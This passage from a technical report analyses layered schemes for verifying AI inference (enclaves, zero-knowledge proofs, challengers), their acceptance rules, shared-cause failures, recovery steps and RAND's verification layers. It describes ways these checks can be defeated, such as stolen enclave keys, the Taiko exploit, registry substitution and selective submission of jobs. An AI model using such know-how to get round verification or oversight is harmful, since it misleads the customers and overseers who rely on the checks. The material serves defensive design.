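Other designs sort requests without a numerical score. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework from the company Nesa with two categories. Critical requests, such as medical diagnoses and large financial decisions, get zero-knowledge proofs. General requests, such as product recommendations and spam filtering, get a check that takes less computation, in which several machines run the same part of the model and compare results. Either category can use enclaves instead.

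Broad categories make it harder to adjust a number until it falls just below a threshold, but someone still has to choose the category, and in Nesa's framework that is the user. That works for a hospital that wants its own results checked, but a patient might want a stronger check than the hospital is willing to pay for.

ERC-8004, a draft standard for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, leaves even more to its users. It lets agents from different organisations find one another and decide whom to trust. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes tiered trust, with "security proportional to value at risk", for tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. The first version offers customer feedback, reruns by validators who have put up money, and attestations from enclaves. A later version adds zero-knowledge proofs. The standard went live on Ethereum's main network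 on 29 January 2026, according to OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*

The standard sets no thresholds, so developers choose which check a $50,000 decision needs. An agent can optionally list the kinds of check it supports. The standard doesn't cover bonds or penalties either, but it provides a shared place to record results. An agent's owner names a validator and posts a hash of the job's inputs and outputs, and the validator responds with a number from 0 to 100. The validator can respond again later, with labels such as "soft finality" and "hard finality". A scheme could use these labels to record provisional and final acceptance, as long as the customer's software reads the label as well as the number.

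Only the agent's owner or operator can request a validation, so the party being inspected decides which jobs to submit and who inspects them. It could submit only its honest work, or name a validator it controls. A high average score in the registry is therefore poor evidence about the jobs it didn't submit.

In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant suggested that validators could check a random sample of outputs instead of rerunning everything. That would take less work, but the sample would be meaningful only with the right procedure. A customer's contract could require the agent to post the hashes of all its jobs. The contract could then draw some of them at random and send those to a validator the customer has chosen. It could also withhold payment until that validator has responded, which gives the agent a reason to submit the jobs it would rather leave out.

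## Deciding what counts as accepted when layers disagree or fail

A scheme with several checks needs a rule for combining their results into one decision. The law firm's software might have to determine whether to accept an output that has a valid signature from the enclave, no proof, and two days left in its challenge window.

### Four acceptance rules

The most lenient rule is to accept a reply if any one layer approves it, and the strictest is to require approval from every layer. A two-of-three rule can accept a reply even if one layer rejects it or is down. A fourth option is to accept a reply provisionally on the enclave's signature and revoke that acceptance if a slower layer later rejects it.

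Suppose, for illustration, that a dishonest provider has a 1% chance of being able to fool the enclave check, a 0.1% chance of being able to fool the proof check and a 5% chance of being able to get past the challengers. Each figure is the chance that the provider can defeat that layer at all, not an error rate per reply, because a provider with a stolen signing key can fool the enclave check every time.

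If the three failures are independent, the chance that the customer accepts a wrong reply is:

- **Any one layer:** 1 − (0.99 × 0.999 × 0.95), or about 6%.
- **All three:** 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.00005%, which is one in two million.
- **Two of three:** *ab* + *ac* + *bc* − 2*abc*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the three failure rates, or about 0.056%. The last term corrects for counting the case where all three fail three times.

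The stricter rules also delay more honest replies. Suppose each layer fails to approve an honest reply 1% of the time because of an outage or fault.

| Rule | Wrong reply accepted | Honest reply held up |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer | 6% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three | 0.056% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.00005% | 3% |
| Enclave now, with a later veto by either of the others | 1% provisionally, 0.00005% finally | 1% provisionally, 3% finally |

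If the hold-ups are outages, a service that needs all three layers is down for about 11 days a year, compared with under three hours for one that needs any two.

The veto figures hold only if the provider must prove every reply. If it proves only 1% of them, the chance of wrong final acceptance rises to about 0.05%, because catching wrong replies then depends almost entirely on the challengers.

The two-of-three rule reduces the risk of wrong acceptance by less than half compared with using the proof alone, which has a failure rate of 0.1%. About 89% of the remaining risk comes from cases where the enclave and the challengers both fail and outvote a sound proof. Requiring both the enclave and the proof to accept, and ignoring the challengers, would reduce wrong acceptance to 0.001%, but it would hold up 2% of honest replies.

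Challengers also differ from the other layers because their silence counts as approval. If nobody outside the provider can read the prompt, that approval is automatic, so a two-of-three rule accepts any reply with either a valid signature or a valid proof. The wrong-acceptance rate is then 1.1%, about 20 times the calculated figure and higher than with the enclave alone. For confidential prompts like the lease, a designer should count the challengers only if they can rerun the model.

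### Buterin's two-of-three proposal

The best-known two-of-three rule comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Buterin (2025), in *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, proposed it for rollups that process ordinary transactions. It works as follows:

- If a zero-knowledge proof and an enclave both support a result, the result is final immediately.
- If only one of them supports it, the result becomes final after seven days, and only if the optimistic check also clearly favours it.
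- An optional security council can change the enclave's program without delay, but must wait 30 days to change the proof system or the optimistic check.

Buterin derives this combination from three goals. The first is immediate finality in normal conditions. Optimistic checks and a council are too slow for that, so proofs or enclaves must fill at least two of the three places. The second is to prevent anything "semi-trusted" from finalising a result alone, so enclaves and the council can fill at most one place between them. The third is to avoid relying too much on proofs, so proof systems can fill only one place. That leaves one proof system, one enclave and one optimistic check.

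The third goal exists because Buterin considered it very plausible that one bug in shared code could affect several proof systems, or that an attacker could keep a bug in one system secret until they found a bug in another. The same attacker is less likely to find bugs in both a proof system and an optimistic check, because the two work so differently.

Engineers from Base asked in the online discussion why the council should be able to change the enclave's program immediately but not the proof system. The two are treated differently because a council that controls the enclave controls only one of the three approvals, which can't finalise anything by itself. If the council could also change the proof system immediately, it would control two.

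Under the illustrative failure rates, the immediate route has a 0.001% chance of accepting a wrong result, and the seven-day route accounts for 98% of the total risk. A result that became final after seven days is therefore weaker evidence than one that took a minute, so a customer should record which route a result took.

An AI service could use the immediate route for requests that FlashProve supports and give final acceptance in about 80 seconds. The seven-day route suits AI services less well than rollups, because challengers can read a rollup's transactions but not a confidential prompt.

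### Base and Taiko

Base switched to a combined system on 28 May 2026, according to Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026). Base credits Buterin's roadmap as the inspiration but uses a different rule. A result can settle after one day if it has both an enclave's approval and a proof, or after five days if it has only one of them and nobody successfully disputes it. The five-day wait replaces Buterin's optimistic check.

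Base gives two reasons for replacing the previous system, which was purely optimistic. Every withdrawal took at least seven days, and a false result could become final if challengers couldn't afford to fight every dispute. A dispute could require hundreds of ether in bonds. Long waits can also lead users to avoid a scheme's checks. Blockworks' *ZK proofs hitting escape velocity* reports Buterin's view that people who won't wait a week turn to services with weaker security.

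Taiko, another rollup, has two verifiers that check enclaves and two that check zero-knowledge proofs, and it requires two of the four to approve. Under the original rule, two enclave approvals were enough, so L2BEAT, a site that analyses rollups, warned that anyone who compromised the enclaves could steal funds.

On 22 June 2026, an attacker stole about $1.7 million from Taiko. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) explains that someone had published an enclave signing key by mistake and that Taiko's contract had a gap in its attestation checks, which together let the attacker register an enclave that didn't protect its own secrets. BlockSec describes only the enclave route, so the attacker presumably used it to obtain both approvals.

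The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit* reported that Taiko stopped producing blocks. Its results weren't updated on Ethereum for seven and a half days. Since 3 August, at least one of the two approvals has had to be a zero-knowledge proof, according to L2BEAT's *Taiko Alethia*.

Taiko's original rule counted approvals regardless of whether they could fail together. An AI provider could make the same mistake by running two enclaves on chips from the same maker and counting them as two layers. An acceptance rule should therefore specify the kinds of evidence required as well as the number of approvals.

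### When layers disagree

A missing verdict, a failed check and contradictory verdicts need different responses. If a proof hasn't arrived, the prover may be slow, so the firm should wait until the deadline and treat the proof as failed if it still hasn't arrived. If a proof fails verification, the provider may have cheated, or it may have served a floating-point reply that its integer prover can't match. Only contradictory verdicts show that a layer is broken, such as a valid signature for "1 March" and a valid proof for "1 June" when both refer to the same record of one run.

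At the illustrative failure rates, the enclave is more likely to be at fault than the proof system. The chance that the enclave is broken and the proof system is sound is 0.01 × 0.999, about ten times the chance of the reverse, 0.001 × 0.99, so the firm should accept the proof. Base similarly lets a proof override an enclave, but whoever submits the proof must then wait seven days in case someone produces another proof that contradicts it.

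If two valid proofs of the same kind contradict each other, the proof system must be unsound. Base then automatically switches off the verifier for that kind of proof. Challengers need to prove only the short part of the result that contains the contradiction.

An AI service could copy this only if its record allows exactly one correct reply. With random sampling and no fixed seed, "1 March" and "Under clause 14, the earliest date is 1 March" could both be genuine replies to the same question, so two honest runs could switch off a sound verifier. Rounding tolerances cause the same problem.

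OpenZeppelin's *Taiko Shasta Protocol Audit* found that two honest provers, one submitting a proof just before a deadline and the other just after, would produce different hashes because the payment terms changed at the deadline. Taiko's contract would have treated the mismatch as a conflict and blocked the result. A conflict rule should compare only the fields that describe the computation, not payments or submission times.

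### Failures with a shared cause

The calculations for the four rules assume that the layers fail independently. Virani's AZR makes the same assumption. For requests that use both an enclave and challengers, Virani multiplies the chance of a hardware failure by the chance that no challenger responds. With a 1% hardware failure rate and three challengers who are each online 99% of the time, the result is one in 100 million.

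But Virani concedes that if whoever breaks the enclave also bribes the challengers, only the hardware figure of one in 100 applies. The two formulas therefore differ by a factor of a million, and choosing between them means judging how attackers behave. Virani recommends the lower figure only where hardware attacks need physical access that would be hard to coordinate with silencing the challengers. A provider that owns its data centre always has physical access, so it should use the higher figure.

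Several kinds of shared cause can defeat layers that look separate:

- **One compiler or model converter.** If the same program prepares the weights for the enclave, the prover and the challengers, an error in it gives all three the same wrong model, and they will agree on the wrong reply. Writing each layer's software separately helps, but different teams can make the same mistake. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports one type of bug in six proof systems.
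- **One operator.** A provider that runs both the enclave and the prover can lose both in one power cut or one break-in. Taiko currently accepts proofs from only two approved provers.
- **One registry of approved models.** Virani describes three independent barriers to model substitution: the hash in the attestation, the hash in the proof and the registry. Virani argues that an attacker would have to defeat all three. But the contract compares both hashes with the registry. If someone lists the 70-billion-parameter model's hash under the larger model's name, a sound enclave and a sound proof will both approve the substitute.
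- **One upgrade key.** Whoever can replace the contract can replace every check in it. OpenZeppelin's *Taiko Shasta Protocol Re-Audit* notes that Taiko's owner role can upgrade the contracts and change the settings of the enclave and proof verifiers.

One layer can also depend on another. In an earlier version of Base's system, operators registered each enclave by submitting a zero-knowledge proof that its attestation was valid. A flaw in that proof system could have let an attacker register a false enclave. If Base also used that proof system to prove results, the attacker could have used the same flaw to get both approvals. The current version checks attestations directly.

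The next table adds a 0.5% chance that a shared cause defeats all three layers at once. For the two-of-three rule, the chance of wrong acceptance becomes 0.5% + (99.5% × 0.056%), or 0.56%.

| What the customer relies on | Independent failures only | With a 0.5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave alone | 1% | 1.5% |
| Proof alone | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Two of three | 0.056% | 0.56% |
| All three | 0.00005% | 0.5% |

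With independent failures, the two-of-three rule is about 18 times as safe as the enclave alone. With the shared cause, it is less than three times as safe as the enclave and only 8% better than the proof alone. Requiring all three layers is about 1,100 times as safe as requiring two when failures are independent, but the shared cause removes almost all of that advantage. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would not help, so the designer should work on the shared cause instead.

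Failures from a 0.5% shared cause are too rare to measure by watching a service run. A designer can instead look for shared causes by breaking one component at a time in a test system, such as by entering the wrong hash in the registry or corrupting the converter's output, and then counting how many layers still approve. If they all do, that component is a shared cause.

### What has been proved about whole schemes

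Neither of the two designs that combine all three checks has a security definition for the whole scheme, which would specify what an attacker can do and what the scheme still guarantees.

Chan and colleagues formally define their protocol as a set of participants, a model registry, a ledger and dispute settings, but they don't define what counts as breaking it. Their security argument covers only whether cheating is profitable.

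Virani goes further and gives theorems, but they mostly combine results about the individual parts. The system's failure rate is an average over the tiers, weighted by each tier's share of requests. With a 1% hardware failure rate and 40% of requests relying on an enclave alone, the average is about 0.4%. That figure doesn't describe any particular request, and an attacker with a stolen key would target the enclave-only tier.

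According to the same theorem, sorting requests by risk costs less than giving them all the same checks, while still meeting a limit on failures. The proof assumes that the enclave-only tier fails no more often than the other tiers, but by Virani's own formulas it fails most often. The cost claim also has an exception, because using an enclave for every request takes 50,000 units of gas per request, while AZR averages 136,000 before batching.

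*Composable Attestation* (2026) sets out a formal model for combining attestations of a system's components into one proof of the whole system's integrity. A provider can replace one component without attesting to all the others again, which could suit a 405-billion-parameter model that runs on several GPUs. But the formal model combines only attestations, while a layered scheme also has to combine them with zero-knowledge proofs and challenges, which rest on different assumptions.

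A joint theorem would have to cover integrity, confidentiality and availability, the three properties that Allen and colleagues distinguish. The table suggests what the theorem should state about each.

| Property | What the theorem should state | Why separate results aren't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The chance of accepting a reply that breaks any part of the claim, provisionally and finally, for each set of layers an attacker might control | Each layer may be right about a different run |
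| Privacy | Everything each party can learn, including from failed proofs, timing and disputes | One layer may reveal what another hides |
| Availability | How long honest parties wait, and how likely an honest provider is to lose its bond, when each layer is down | A missing verdict from one layer may block the others |

All three statements must hold for the same scheme under the same assumptions. One theorem might show that replies are correct if an honest challenger can read every prompt, and another that prompts stay private if no outsider can read them. Both theorems could be true, but no scheme could have both guarantees because their assumptions conflict. The theorem should also cover many requests at once, since attackers can retry and combine what they learn from different replies.

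### Privacy gets weaker with more layers

Adding layers can reduce the chance that a wrong reply is accepted, but it can't make the prompt more private. If the enclave, the prover and the challengers all receive the prompt, it leaks if any one of them fails to protect it, so the whole scheme is no more private than its least private layer.

If the same failure rates apply to privacy, the chance of a leak is 6% under every acceptance rule, the same as the chance of wrong acceptance under the most lenient rule. Requiring all three layers to approve doesn't reduce this risk, because the firm has already disclosed the lease to all three.

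In AZR's privacy theorem, Virani states that the weights stay secret in every tier unless the hardware fails. This doesn't account for the middle tier's challengers, who need the weights to rerun the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Virani says that optimistic checks violate the secrecy of the weights and the privacy of the prompt, because the parties must post data publicly to settle a dispute.

A designer can limit the risk of leaks by choosing extra layers that don't let anyone else read the prompt. If the prover runs in the same enclave as the model, the proof strengthens the evidence without giving anyone else access to the lease, and the chance of a leak is about 1.1% at the illustrative rates. Another option is to release prompts to challengers for only a random 1% of replies, with the customers' consent. The firm should be able to opt out and get a proof or a human check instead.

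### Recovering from a broken layer

Someone has to be able to declare a layer broken. At Base, contradictory proofs automatically switch off a verifier, and a guardian can block individual results or invalidate all those created before a certain moment. These powers can stop the system from accepting a result but can't approve one. An AI service should limit such powers in the same way and make a layer easy to suspend but hard to restore, because a mistaken stop only delays honest replies, while a mistaken approval lets a wrong one through.

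Automatic switches have caused problems of their own. Researchers reported three in an audit contest before Base launched its system:

- joohhnnn8 (2026), in *short zk range proof can be accepted as a full aggregateverifier interval*, found that a proof covering only part of a result could pass as a proof of the whole and cause the contract to switch off a sound verifier for everyone.
- Meadowlark14896 (2026) found that if the rule required both kinds of approval, switching off one verifier would leave pending results stuck and lock up their bonds. Base's current contracts let the proposer recover the bond from some stuck results after 14 days.
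- silverologist (2026) found that switching off a verifier stopped new approvals, but its earlier approvals still counted towards pending results.

The last problem is especially serious under a two-of-three rule. If the enclave is broken but its approvals still count, an attacker has a 5.1% chance of success, because they need to defeat only one of the other two layers. If the scheme ignores the enclave and requires both remaining layers to approve, the chance falls to 0.005%. The stricter rule would delay about 2% of honest replies, which is acceptable during an emergency.

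A recovery procedure for an AI service could follow these steps:

1. **Suspend the layer.** Anyone with contradictory evidence can trigger this automatically. A small group that includes customers can also do it on a credible report, such as news of a stolen key, but its suspension expires after a few days unless a larger group confirms it.
2. **Remove its keys.** The operators must remove every signing key that the layer had registered. At Base, revoking a certificate blocks new registrations but doesn't affect enclaves that have already registered.
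3. **Recount pending replies.** The scheme discards the broken layer's approvals, requires both remaining layers, and restarts the challenge window.
4. **Recheck earlier replies.** The provider proves or reruns replies from the period when the layer may have been broken, starting with those that had the most at stake. Customers learn which of their replies are in doubt, including final ones.
5. **Restore the layer.** Outside reviewers check the repair, and customers get notice before the layer's approvals count again.

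Faster proofs have made the fourth step practical. A service with a million replies a day and a seven-day window would have seven million replies to recheck. At FlashProve's batch speed, proving that many 1,024-token requests would take about 18,000 GPU-hours. With 1,000 GPUs, the provider could finish in 18 hours for about $54,000, at $3 per GPU-hour. This would work only if FlashProve supported the model and the provider had kept the text and served the integer version.

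The firm's lease is too long for FlashProve, so if someone discovers on Wednesday that an enclave key was stolen, the firm's reply from Monday no longer has a valid approval. The firm should treat the date in the reply as unverified and have a lawyer confirm it before the client gives notice.

The power to change the acceptance rule needs tighter limits than the power to suspend a layer. At Taiko, four of the five members of a security council can upgrade the contracts immediately, so users have no time to withdraw their money if they object. A normal upgrade needs three members and takes at least 17 days, because token holders have 10 days to veto it and a seven-day delay follows. Buterin's 30-day delay would give users a similar chance to leave, but few rollups have reached that standard. Kim (2026) quotes a February post in which Buterin wrote that progress had been much slower and harder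 than expected.

A customer outside a blockchain can avoid most of this problem by keeping the acceptance rule in its own software. If that software requires both an enclave signature and a proof, the provider can't reduce the requirement to a signature alone. The customer can also tighten the rule at any time without a council's approval.

### RAND's six approaches

States that want to check one another's AI development face the same questions on a larger scale. RAND, an American research organisation, published a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which sets out six "largely independent" layers of verification:

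1. security features built into AI chips
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure signs of activity, such as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Baker and colleagues intend each layer, if fully implemented, to be enough to verify compliance on its own, with the others as backup in case it fails. The first layer resembles an enclave, and the third includes rerunning part of the declared work, but the layers are also meant to detect undeclared computing.

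The six layers check for violations, so a state would probably accept that its rival is complying only if none of them raises an alarm. This is the strictest of the four acceptance rules. If each layer had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and they were independent, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But if each also had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would raise a false alarm in more than a quarter of inspections of an honest state. An alarm should therefore start an investigation rather than count as proof of a violation. Where a verification mechanism can also enforce the rules, for example by disabling chips, Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve its use.

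These layers differ from one another more than an enclave, a proof and a challenger do, since a flaw in a chip doesn't affect what an engineer tells an inspector. But they share some causes of failure. The intercepted data and the sensor readings may both need analysis on trusted computers, so an attacker who compromised those computers could defeat two layers. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the few people who know about a violation are loyal and lie well. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state could probably get around the technical layers until research progresses, while the layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

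A commercial scheme could borrow the human layers. A provider that substitutes models at scale needs staff to set up the servers, and some of those staff will know which model is running. A whistleblower programme with legal protection and a reward could expose a provider that had stolen a signing key and silenced the challengers, though it wouldn't verify the reply about the lease.
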